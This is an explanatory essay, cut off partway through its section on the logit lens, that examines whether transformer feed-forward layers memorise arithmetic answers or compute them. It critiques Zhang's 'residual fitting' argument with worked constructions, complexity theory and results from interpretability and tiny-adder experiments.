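# Do transformers store answers or compute them? Residual fitting and memorisation in feed-forward layers

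## What attention and feed-forward layers do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design dating from 2017. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

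Transformer language models often get sums right, although nobody programmed the rules of arithmetic into them. Training only adjusted their weights to give a higher probability to each next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. A correct sum might therefore come from something like a lookup table or something like a calculation. Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that feed-forward layers cannot carry out exact symbolic operations and so end up memorising patterns. That argument depends on what attention and feed-forward layers can each compute.

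### Tokens, and what happens to numbers

A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token each, and rarer words are split into several. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a body of text. This method splits numbers inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for only some three-digit numbers, so 710 might be one token and 711 two.

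Most later developers set a rule for splitting numbers into tokens. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama use one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one to three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that Qwen also uses single-digit tokens, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models use tokens of up to three digits.

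Cutting numbers into three-digit chunks from the left splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but splits the eight-digit sum 11831536 into 118, 315 and 36, so the chunks no longer line up by place value. Commas force the cut from the right (8, 302, 080). On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, Singh and Strouse raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent with commas alone, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9. *IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator into Llama 3.1, gives a plausible reason. When numbers are cut from the left, a digit's place value depends on the length of the whole number, which is harder to learn. The GPT models in the test date from March 2023, but a wrong sum can still reflect the format of the number rather than the method of adding.

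The running example is the prompt "23 × 17 =". Llama 3 has a single token for each of the two numbers. Gemma and Qwen need two tokens for a two-digit number, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts three for Mistral and Phi because it includes an extra leading-space token. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, reports that every integer from 0 to 1000 is one token in Llama-3-8B, so that model can output the answer, 391, in one step. A model that tokenises each digit separately has to produce 3, then 9, then 1.

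### The residual stream

Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised this way of describing the network: every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after block $l$,

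$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Each contribution stays unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Current models also rescale this vector before each layer uses it, but the formulas here leave that step out.

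After the last block $L$, the network turns the vector at the final position $n$ into a prediction. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the final vector is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, x_n^{L}).$$

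*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula with the rescaling included. Since the final vector is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, the logit of "391" is also a sum, with one term from each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers use this sum to measure how much any one layer or neuron directly raises or lowers a given token's logit.

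### Attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. For position $i$, one head computes

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The value matrix $W_V$ maps the vector at position $j$ into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to full width. To compute the weights $a_{ij}$, the head takes the dot product of $W_Q x_i$ with each $W_K x_j$, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to one over $j$. The condition $j \le i$ means a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

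A head outputs a weighted average of transformed input vectors. Because $W_O W_V$ can rotate and stretch the input vectors, a head can add a vector in a direction that none of them pointed in. The operation is linear in the $x_j$ if the weights $a_{ij}$ are held fixed, but attention is nonlinear because those weights depend on the input.

### Feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layer has no access to other positions. In its original form it computes

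$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. $W_1$ typically has four times as many rows as the residual stream has dimensions. Each row $k_u$ of $W_1$, together with the matching column $v_u$ of $W_2$, makes up one neuron, and the layer's output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u \text{ReLU}(k_u \cdot x + b_{1,u})\, v_u + b_2 .$$

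*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets this form as a memory, with $k_u$ as the key and $v_u$ as the value.

A sum of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Such a sum can represent some functions exactly, such as the absolute value, which takes two neurons: $\text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$. It can only approximate curved functions such as $z^2$ or the product of two inputs. Adding neurons allows more and smaller pieces, so the layer can get as close as desired to these functions over a bounded range, but it never matches them exactly.

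Many current models use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a family of gated versions, in which the layer multiplies two linear functions of the input entry by entry, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. The version called SwiGLU is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\big(\text{Swish}(W x) \odot V x\big), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

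where $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. In Shazeer's text-filling test it brought the loss on unseen text down from 1.677 to 1.636 at equal size. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) describes SwiGLU as the common choice in modern transformers.

The gate lets the layer multiply two numbers exactly. Suppose earlier layers have encoded $a$ and $b$ along two directions of the vector that enters the layer. One gated neuron can compute $\text{Swish}(a)\,b$, and a second, with both signs flipped, can compute $\text{Swish}(-a)(-b)$. Since $\text{Swish}(a) - \text{Swish}(-a) = a$, their sum is exactly $ab$. This shows that suitable weights exist, but it isn't evidence that training finds them. The network would also have to turn $ab$ into a high logit for the right token.

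Feed-forward layers hold most of the network's weights. Geva and colleagues count $8d^2$ weights in each block's feed-forward layer and $4d^2$ in its attention layer, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of layer parameters in BERT and the GPT series. The gated form uses three matrices instead of two, but Shazeer kept the number of weights the same by cutting the number of neurons by a third.

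Feed-forward layers hold a much higher share of the parameters in mixture-of-experts models, where each block has many alternative feed-forward layers ("experts") and uses only a few for any one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 128 experts per block for the larger model, with 4 active at a time. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey, lists 116.8 billion parameters for it, of which 5.1 billion are active per token. The other 111.7 billion belong to the 124 idle experts in each block, so the experts together must hold well over 95 percent of the model's parameters.

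### One prompt, one pass

In a model with one token per number, the vector at "=" in "23 × 17 =" starts as the embedding of "=" and contains nothing about 23 or 17. In the first block, one attention head might put most of its weight on "23" and add a transformed copy of that token's vector at the "=" position, while another does the same for "17". Some of the combining can happen earlier in the text, since the position of "17" also receives information from "23" and "×". The feed-forward layer then processes the updated vector at "=". A neuron there might become active only for this pair of numbers and add a vector that raises the logit of "391". Neurons could also respond to the final digits 3 and 7 and raise the logits of all numbers ending in 1. The next block repeats the process with different weights, and Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks.

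A forward pass runs the input through all the blocks once and produces one token. To produce longer text, the model appends that token to the input and runs again. If 391 takes three tokens, one per digit, the first pass must determine the hundreds digit before the lower digits are generated, so it must already account for any carry from them.

When a model writes out the steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the input, and later passes can use it as text. Zhang's example is 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 7 = 161, 230 + 161 = 391. Zhang cites a proof by Li and colleagues that a transformer of fixed depth without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a shallow circuit can handle however long the input grows, and that with $T$ written steps it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can.

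*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight frontier models on nine kinds of numerical task and found that they depended on long chains of reasoning tokens to calculate. A chatbot's correct multiplication of large numbers is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of what a model can compute in one forward pass.

### Looking inside

The experiments repeatedly use three tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the units digit of the answer, from the network's internal vectors. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes a correlation but does not show whether the network uses the information.

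Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checking what the network can no longer do. Zeroing in particular can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the method rather than from losing the component.

Activation patching tests whether an internal value causes a model's output by replacing it with the value from a run on another input. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran a model on 347 + 231 (which is 578) with a chosen group of neurons set to their values from 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, with only the units digit changed.

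Yan studied three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B using patching and ablation. Yan took pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly and copied residual stream vectors from one run into the other. Up to layer 16, replacing the vector at the last position never carried over the other prompt's answer, whereas replacing the vectors at all earlier positions did so about 99 percent of the time. From layer 17 on, the results were reversed. Yan then zeroed all attention from a given layer to the end. Starting just past the boundary left accuracy at 99.9 percent or better, while starting one layer earlier reduced it to roughly zero. In the later half of the network, the feed-forward layers seem to complete the computation at the last position largely without attention.

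When a transformer is asked to multiply two two-digit numbers and outputs "391", the output does not show whether it retrieved a stored answer or computed one, since both would make the same token rank highest. Space alone does not rule out a separate entry for every product. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, small by present standards, already had 65,536 feed-forward neurons. Even a full account of where the answer first appears would not explain how the model produced it. A vector passed to later layers might contain the finished result, or it might contain the two operands, which those layers would still have to combine.

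## The argument that feed-forward layers must memorise

An argument about the architecture might rule out either retrieval or computation, even if the output "391" alone can't show which one a network used. Zhang attempts such an argument in *Comprehension Without Competence*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Language models can describe an arithmetic method perfectly and then get the sum wrong, which Zhang attributes to embeddings that blur numbers with dates and version numbers, feed-forward layers that cannot calculate, and a training objective that does nothing to connect explaining a method with carrying it out. The claim about feed-forward layers is meant to hold even if the embeddings represent numbers perfectly. It rests on four premises.

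1. At the "=" in "43 × 78 =", attention can only output weighted averages of the vectors for 43, ×, 78 and =. The vector for the answer is not among those averages, so attention can identify the problem but cannot produce the result.
2. The result must therefore come from the feed-forward layers. A ReLU feed-forward layer is piecewise linear, and no piecewise linear function multiplies exactly.
3. Because the layers cannot multiply, gradient descent makes them memorise a table that maps patterns to results.
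4. Every layer is in the same position, so each one adds a memorised fragment to the residual stream, and the fragments together approximate the answer.

Zhang's name for this outcome is residual fitting.

### The role specialization theorem

The third version of the paper turns the first three premises into a theorem. Zhang states that under gradient descent on the next-token loss, a transformer's three sets of weights "necessarily specialize into distinct computational roles": embeddings become averages over all the contexts in which a token occurs, attention encodes which operation applies to which operands, and feed-forward layers hold a memorised mapping from that encoding to the result.

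The proof sketch begins with the loss. For the model to answer correctly, the final vector $x^{L}$ must have a larger dot product with the vector for "3354" than with the vector for any other token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final vector is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{L}} = E^{\top}(p - y),$$

where $E$ is the matrix of token vectors, $p$ holds the model's probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A step against this gradient moves the final vector towards the correct token and away from tokens with too much probability. Zhang then asks which weights could supply that movement. Embeddings have too many other contexts to serve, and premise 1 excludes attention, which leaves the feed-forward layers.

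Let $K$ be the set of vectors that attention produces for the multiplications in the training data. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough feed-forward layer can match any continuous function on $K$ as closely as desired, but the theorem guarantees nothing outside $K$. Zhang concludes that on a new problem the layer interpolates between memorised neighbours and gives an "essentially random" answer.

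Most of this is compatible with a network that calculates. The gradient formula holds for every network with this loss, and it describes which final vectors score well, not how the layers should produce them. The network may still succeed outside $K$ without a guarantee, because many different settings of the weights fit the training examples, and behaviour on new problems depends on which of them training finds. Zhang concludes that the optimisation converges to memorising because exact computation is impossible, so "necessarily" depends on premises 1 and 2.

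The first version had no such theorem. Zhang argued from the architecture alone that feed-forward layers "resort to residual fitting by memorizing patterns". In the example of 23 × 17, the first layer adds a fragment that starts to move the vector towards 391, later layers refine it, and the last makes a final adjustment. The equations for this running sum left out attention's output, so the final vector was the embedding plus the feed-forward contributions. In the third version, Zhang restores attention's output, mostly replaces "residual fitting" with "pattern storage", and adds an argument from complexity theory. The emphasis also moves from what feed-forward layers can do to what gradient descent trains them to do. But the proof still uses the claim that exact multiplication is impossible, so that claim still needs checking.

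### Can attention produce a new vector?

Zhang correctly states in the appendix that the output of attention lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Zhang then concludes that attention cannot produce the direction for 3354, because that token's embedding lies outside the hull of the *embeddings* of 43, ×, 78 and =. The two hulls differ, because the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ transform each input $x_j$. A head's output lies in the hull of the vectors $W_O W_V x_j$, and training can put those vectors almost anywhere.

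LLaMA-2, the model in Zhang's experiments, has both matrices. The module list in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) shows a 4096 × 4096 value projection and an output projection of the same size in each of 32 blocks. Let $e$ be the desired direction and let $u$ be any vector with $u \cdot x_j \neq 0$ for some input $x_j$. The matrix $e\,u^{\top}$ maps $x_j$ to a multiple of $e$, and because it has rank one, even a very narrow head can implement it. Zhang's main text has a stronger condition, that the answer lies outside the *span* of the inputs, but the same matrix can also map inputs out of their span.

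There is a real restriction on attention nearby. With its weights held fixed, a head can only add up one term from each token, so it can't look at 23 and 17 jointly. This turns out to be less limiting than it sounds, because the network's last step compares scores across the whole vocabulary. Take "23 + 17 =", and suppose each number's embedding contains its value along one direction, while "=" contains a constant 1 along another. A head that attends equally to all four tokens and multiplies the average by four adds $s = 40$ to the vector at "=". Now let the unembedding row for each number $c$ be $(2c, -c^2)$ along those two directions. The logit of $c$ is

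$$2cs - c^2 = s^2 - (c-s)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = s$. This network adds any two numbers whose sum is in its vocabulary, and it has no feed-forward layers at all. If the embeddings contain $\log n$ instead of $n$, the same network multiplies, since $\log 23 + \log 17 = \log 391$. In that case the scores of neighbouring numbers are so close that 32-bit arithmetic can't reliably tell 391 from 392, but the obstacle is rounding rather than averaging.

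Zhang's example also has a problem with tokens. Because LLaMA-2 uses one token per digit, as its developers report in *Llama 2* (2023), it has no vector for "3354". It receives 4, 3, ×, 7, 8 and =, and the first token it has to predict is 3, which is already among the inputs. By Zhang's own hull criterion, attention could produce three of the four digits of 3354, all except the 5. That shows the criterion is measuring the wrong thing, because the hard part is determining which digit comes next, not having a vector for it. (Llama 3.1 has no single token for 3354 either, since its number tokens hold at most three digits.)

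### What piecewise linear layers can do exactly

The proof of premise 2 compares derivatives. The product $xy$ has mixed second derivative $\partial^2 (xy)/\partial x\, \partial y = 1$ everywhere, whereas a piecewise linear function has second derivatives of zero inside each flat piece, so the two cannot coincide over any region. This is correct for real numbers, though Zhang states the theorem only for an unbounded domain. In the first version, Zhang accepts that feed-forward layers can approximate multiplication as closely as desired within any bounded region, but objects that symbolic computation requires exact results "across potentially unbounded inputs". The multiplier in a 64-bit processor does not meet that requirement either, because its inputs have a fixed size.

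Arithmetic on whole numbers needs the right value only at isolated points, and a piecewise linear function can have a crease at every one of them. For whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 99,

$$xy = \sum_{k=1}^{197}\text{ReLU}(x+y-k) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{98}\text{ReLU}(x-k) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{98}\text{ReLU}(y-k).$$

This works because $\text{ReLU}(n-1) + \text{ReLU}(n-2) + \dots$ adds up to $n(n-1)/2$ for a whole number $n$. To multiply 23 by 17, the sums for $n = 40$, 23 and 17 are 780, 253 and 136, and 780 − 253 − 136 = 391. The formula uses 393 neurons and gets all 10,000 pairs exactly right, so it can't be a table with an entry for each pair. A single feed-forward layer in the small model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons.

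The network's result doesn't even have to be exact. The unembedding from the addition example picks the token closest to the computed value, so any error below one half leaves the answer correct. Zhang argues that the discreteness of tokens makes errors more harmful, since a small error in the final vector produces a completely wrong token. This is true only of errors that cross the halfway point between tokens.

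The formula does get expensive. Numbers below $N$ need $4N - 7$ neurons, which is 3,993 for three-digit numbers and 39,993 for four-digit numbers. Longer sums need a procedure that works on digits, as written arithmetic does, and its steps are also piecewise linear. When adding two numbers column by column, the sum $s$ of a column, including any carry from the right, is between 0 and 19. Then

$$\text{carry} = \text{ReLU}(s-9) - \text{ReLU}(s-10), \qquad \text{digit} = s - 10 \cdot \text{carry}.$$

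Both terms are zero up to $s = 9$. At $s = 10$ the first term becomes 1, and after that both rise together, so their difference stays at 1. In 347 + 285, the units column gives 7 + 5 = 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens column gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The answer is 632, and every step is exact.

ReLU neurons can also compute logic exactly. For bits $a$ and $b$, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is 1 only when both are 1, so one neuron computes AND, which is the same as multiplication on bits. NOT is $1-a$, and any logic circuit can be built from AND and NOT, so a stack of ReLU layers can run any fixed circuit given enough neurons and layers. Written multiplication also needs products of single digits, which take 33 neurons by the formula above, and larger carries, which take two neurons for each multiple of ten.

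All of this concerns ReLU layers, but LLaMA-2 uses gated SwiGLU layers, as the feed-forward formula in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) shows. Two SwiGLU neurons can multiply exactly, so Zhang's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to LLaMA-2, the model whose layers Zhang measured. Zhang acknowledges in the limitations section that the analysis focuses on ReLU networks and may not carry over to other activation functions.

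Even with ReLU layers, a whole transformer would not be piecewise linear, because attention multiplies queries by keys and the normalisation step before each LLaMA-2 layer divides the vector by a measure of its length, which depends on every entry. Zhang sets normalisation aside in a footnote as a mere rescaling that can't enable symbolic computation, but the proof about a single ReLU layer does not cover a network that also contains attention and normalisation.

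### Multiplication and TC⁰

In the third version, Zhang argues from complexity theory that constant-depth transformers can only compute functions in TC⁰, and that multiplication lies "fundamentally outside" TC⁰ because carries must propagate one after another. The claim about transformers is a standard result under suitable assumptions about numerical precision, but Zhang is wrong about multiplication.

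AC⁰ and TC⁰ describe families of logic circuits, with one circuit for each input length $n$. AC⁰ circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a gate may have any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with $n$, and the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay below a fixed limit. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count in a constant number of steps, which AC⁰ circuits can't do.

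Multiplication lies outside AC⁰ because it can be used to count. To count the ones among the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, we can write them with zeros in between as 1000101 and multiply by 1010101. The product is 1010203020201, and the 3 in the middle is the number of ones. The same method works for longer lists with wider gaps.

Threshold gates remove the difficulty. Multiplying two binary numbers means adding shifted copies of one of them, and most of the work is counting the ones in each column. A circuit can also compute all the carries at once, by checking for each column whether a carry enters it. Hardware designers call this carry lookahead. In decimal addition, a carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right has digits that sum to 10 or more and every column in between has digits that sum to at least 9.

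In 2002 Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved that even division is in TC⁰, as is iterated multiplication, which multiplies a whole list of numbers together. Multiplying two numbers is the simplest case of iterated multiplication. Their result holds for a strict version of the class in which a very simple program must be able to generate the circuits. Their *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (2014) retracts part of one corollary but leaves the main theorem in place.

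*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer's ability to multiply depends on the precision of its internal values. The proofs assume that numbers arrive in tokens of a few digits each, as in real models, and that the network outputs the answer token by token without intermediate steps. If the number of bits per internal value grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer of constant depth and width of order $n^2$ can multiply $n$-digit numbers. If the number of bits is fixed, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can multiply numbers of every length, because such transformers can only compute functions in AC⁰, which does not include multiplication. Transformers can add two numbers in both cases.

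Feng and colleagues treat 32-bit arithmetic as satisfying the logarithmic condition at realistic input lengths, and formats such as 4-bit integers as the constant case. Their experiments fit the theory: small transformers trained from scratch and Llama-3.1-8B Instruct could add at either precision, but did worse at multiplication and at adding many numbers when precision was lower. So transformers do have a proven limit on multiplication, but it comes from low numerical precision, not from TC⁰. The positive theorem also doesn't meet Zhang's demand for unbounded inputs, because the width has to grow with the length of the numbers and no one network handles them all.

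### Transformers built by hand

The constructions above implement parts of a procedure, but people have also built transformers that carry out complete ones. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates programs written in a small language for sequence operations into transformer weights. Its example programs include sorting a sequence and checking whether brackets balance. Nobody trains these networks, so they can't have memorised their answers from data.

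For arithmetic, the most extreme examples come from AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos maintains for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could, and they produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. An entry must contain self-attention, output the sum one token at a time using decoding code that would work for any other task, and get at least 99 percent of 10,000 random sums right. The contest has separate categories for trained weights and weights that people set by hand. Papailiopoulos calls the hand-set entries a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition.

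By April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and made no errors. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI research agent had produced an adder with 5 parameters, which was correct on all 10,000 random sums and the 10 edge cases. These totals somewhat understate the networks' size, because the contest counts a repeated weight once and doesn't count fixed position encodings. Several hand-coded entries handle carries with a "two-hinge" ReLU step, which appears to be the two-neuron formula above. Several also use a "parabolic" output layer, apparently the same idea as the $(2c, -c^2)$ rows.

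The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains one design with 36 parameters (95 counting every non-zero entry in the full matrices). Its attention weights shrink tenfold with each step along the sequence, which gives every digit its place value. Attention adds the digits of both numbers and subtracts the answer digits already written, so its output tracks the part of the sum still to be written. The feed-forward layer compares this remainder with each possible next digit and gives the closest one the highest logit. This reverses Zhang's division of labour, since attention does the adding and the feed-forward layer only selects the digit. The design relies on a slightly modified softmax, and it needs 64-bit numbers because a single value has to hold an eleven-digit sum.

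### What training finds

A defender of Zhang can give up premises 1 and 2 and keep the conclusion. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but Zhang's third version is mainly about which weights gradient descent reaches. A network that could multiply may still learn a table if the table is easier to find. The blog post takes a similar view of the 36-parameter adder and expresses doubt that a transformer could "really feasibly learn" it. The adder's enormous logits would make training unstable, and practically nobody trains in 64-bit precision. In the April 2026 standings, the best trained entry needed 62 parameters and the best hand-coded one needed 10. Papailiopoulos says this gap exists because hand-coded solutions don't have to be discoverable by gradient descent.

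The trained entries, however, are a problem for the theorem as Zhang states it. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a 57-parameter transformer from random starting weights until it got all 10,010 test sums right. Stored as 32-bit numbers, those parameters take up 1,824 bits, enough to store about fifty sums of this size. The feed-forward layer has two neurons, which Zarechnev identifies as carry detectors, and a version with only one neuron failed. For roughly the first third of training, which Zarechnev calls the memorisation phase, the network got many individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Then accuracy on complete sums jumped, a pattern known as grokking. Gradient descent on next-digit prediction can therefore produce a feed-forward layer that is not a table of memorised results.

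Zarechnev had to tailor the training to the task. The training data consisted only of additions, written with the lowest digit first, starting with short numbers and heavily over-representing long chains of carries. Under an earlier training schedule with fewer of those chains, only about one random starting point in ten led to a working adder. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums are a tiny part of the material and nobody arranges them to make learning easier. Zhang restricts the paper to models pretrained on natural language, and answers an earlier result on networks trained only on arithmetic by saying that such networks avoid the competing contexts real models face. That reasonably defends the narrower claim that pretraining on text tends to produce memorised patterns, but it doesn't support a theorem about what next-token prediction necessarily does.

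In this narrower form, premise 3 is an empirical claim about trained weights. Evidence from networks trained only on arithmetic mostly counts against memorisation as a general rule. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* found that a one-layer model splits addition into separate streams for each digit, and UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a trained model that stores partial products and retrieves them when needed. For pretrained models, Zhang relies on Nikankin and colleagues, who found a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm, and on a test in which chatbots failed at long multiplications despite step-by-step guidance. But heuristics differ from a table of pattern-to-result mappings because each one can apply to many problems the model has never seen.

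Zhang's evidence for premise 4 is that the vectors inside LLaMA-2 gradually become more similar to the final vector from layer to layer. The premise combines a fact about the architecture with a claim about memory. Every transformer with a residual stream builds its answer by adding up the outputs of its layers, whatever those layers do. This would also be true of a network that did arithmetic by writing the carry into the stream in one block and the finished digit in the next.

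## What gradual convergence across layers shows

Several older ideas about deep networks, none of which involve memory, also predict the gradual convergence that Zhang offers as evidence for the fourth premise.

### Residual fitting and its relatives

Zhang uses "residual fitting" to mean that each feed-forward layer responds to a pattern in the current vector by adding a correction it memorised during training, and that these corrections together bring the vector close to the answer. This description combines two claims, that the network approaches the answer through many partial corrections and that those corrections come from memory.

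The residual connection implies neither, because the outputs of the layers add up to the final vector even in a network with random weights.

Zhang's term better describes boosting, an older machine learning method. Boosting trains a simple model, trains a second model on the first one's errors (called residuals), and adds up the outputs. If the first model gives 350 for 23 × 17, the second model's target is 41. Transformers, by contrast, normally train all their blocks at once on a single loss, so no block has its own target. An early block can therefore learn to write something that doesn't improve the prediction by itself, such as a carry, because a later block uses it.

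Iterative inference is a claim about what trained blocks do, namely that each one refines a single running estimate. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made this precise for residual networks, a family of image classifiers. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss the network would have if its output layer read the vector $x$ directly, and let $\Delta^m$ be everything that block $m$ adds to the vector. As long as the updates are small,

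$$\mathcal{L}(x^L) \approx \mathcal{L}(x^l) + \sum_{m=l+1}^{L} \Delta^m \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x^{m-1})}{\partial x^{m-1}}.$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, which tends to make each update point against the gradient and so reduce the loss a little. In the image classifiers, the average cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block, and most negative for the later ones. The first few blocks often changed the vector far more than later blocks did, and removing them ruined accuracy in two of the four architectures. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later blocks refine them.

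This definition doesn't involve memory, since a block can reduce the loss by either retrieving something or calculating it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, with about 16 million tokens of general text. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. Although that is far above chance for vectors this long, it means that at most 0.25 percent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could include almost anything, such as intermediate results for later blocks.

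### Zhang's similarity experiment

Zhang used prompts such as "23 × 96 =" and "63.7 + 3.5 =", with ten for each operation. Zhang then compared the vector at the last position after each layer with the vector after the final layer. Similarity to the final vector rose from about 0.07 at the start to about 0.48 in the late layers. The increase was 0.404 for multiplication and 0.407 for addition. Zhang calls this "direct neural evidence for residual pattern fitting rather than algorithmic computation".

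Adding up random vectors would also produce a rising curve. Suppose each block adds a vector perpendicular to everything already there, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions very nearly are. Then $x^l \cdot x^L = \lVert x^l\rVert^2$, and if similarity means cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x^l, x^L) = \frac{\lVert x^l\rVert}{\lVert x^L\rVert}.$$

With 32 updates of equal length and a negligible starting vector, this is $\sqrt{l/32}$, which is 0.18 after the first block, 0.5 after the eighth and 0.71 after the sixteenth. If later blocks add longer vectors, the curve starts lower and rises later. Real updates may be similar, since Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found only weak correlation between neighbouring updates in Pythia-410m on ordinary web text in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*.

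A network that follows a procedure could also produce the curve. In written multiplication of 23 × 17, the running total is first 230 and then 391. A network that kept this running total in its residual stream could move closer to its final state with each step, without having memorised any products of two-digit numbers.

The curves for addition and multiplication are nearly identical, which is a problem for Zhang's account. The impossibility proof is about multiplication, whereas addition is linear and ReLU layers can compute it exactly. If the multiplication curve came from layers memorising because they can't multiply, the addition curve ought to look different. The similarity suggests that both curves come from something the network does with any prompt.

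It also isn't clear that the final vector represents the answer. LLaMA-2 tokenises each digit separately, so at "=" it has to predict only the first digit of the result, or perhaps the space before it. And a model converges on its final vector even when it is about to give a wrong answer.

Zhang reports no controls that would help here. Prompts like "The capital of France is" would show whether the curve is specific to arithmetic. A network known to run a procedure, such as a hand-built adder, would show whether computing an answer produces a different curve. A network trained on sums with randomly assigned answers, which it could only memorise, would show what curve memorisation produces. Zhang predicts that gradual convergence will appear in all transformer families, but we would also expect this if the curve comes from the residual connection.

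### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A more informative measurement asks which token the network would output if it stopped early. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining blocks and applies the unembedding matrix straight to an intermediate vector:

$$\tilde{p}^{\,l} = \text{softmax}(W_U\, x^l).$$

(The rescaling step is again left out.) For "23 × 17 =" in a model with one token per number, this method could show whether 391 rises through the ranking gradually or suddenly, and whether the partial product 230 (23 × 10) ranks high in the layers before 391 reaches the top.

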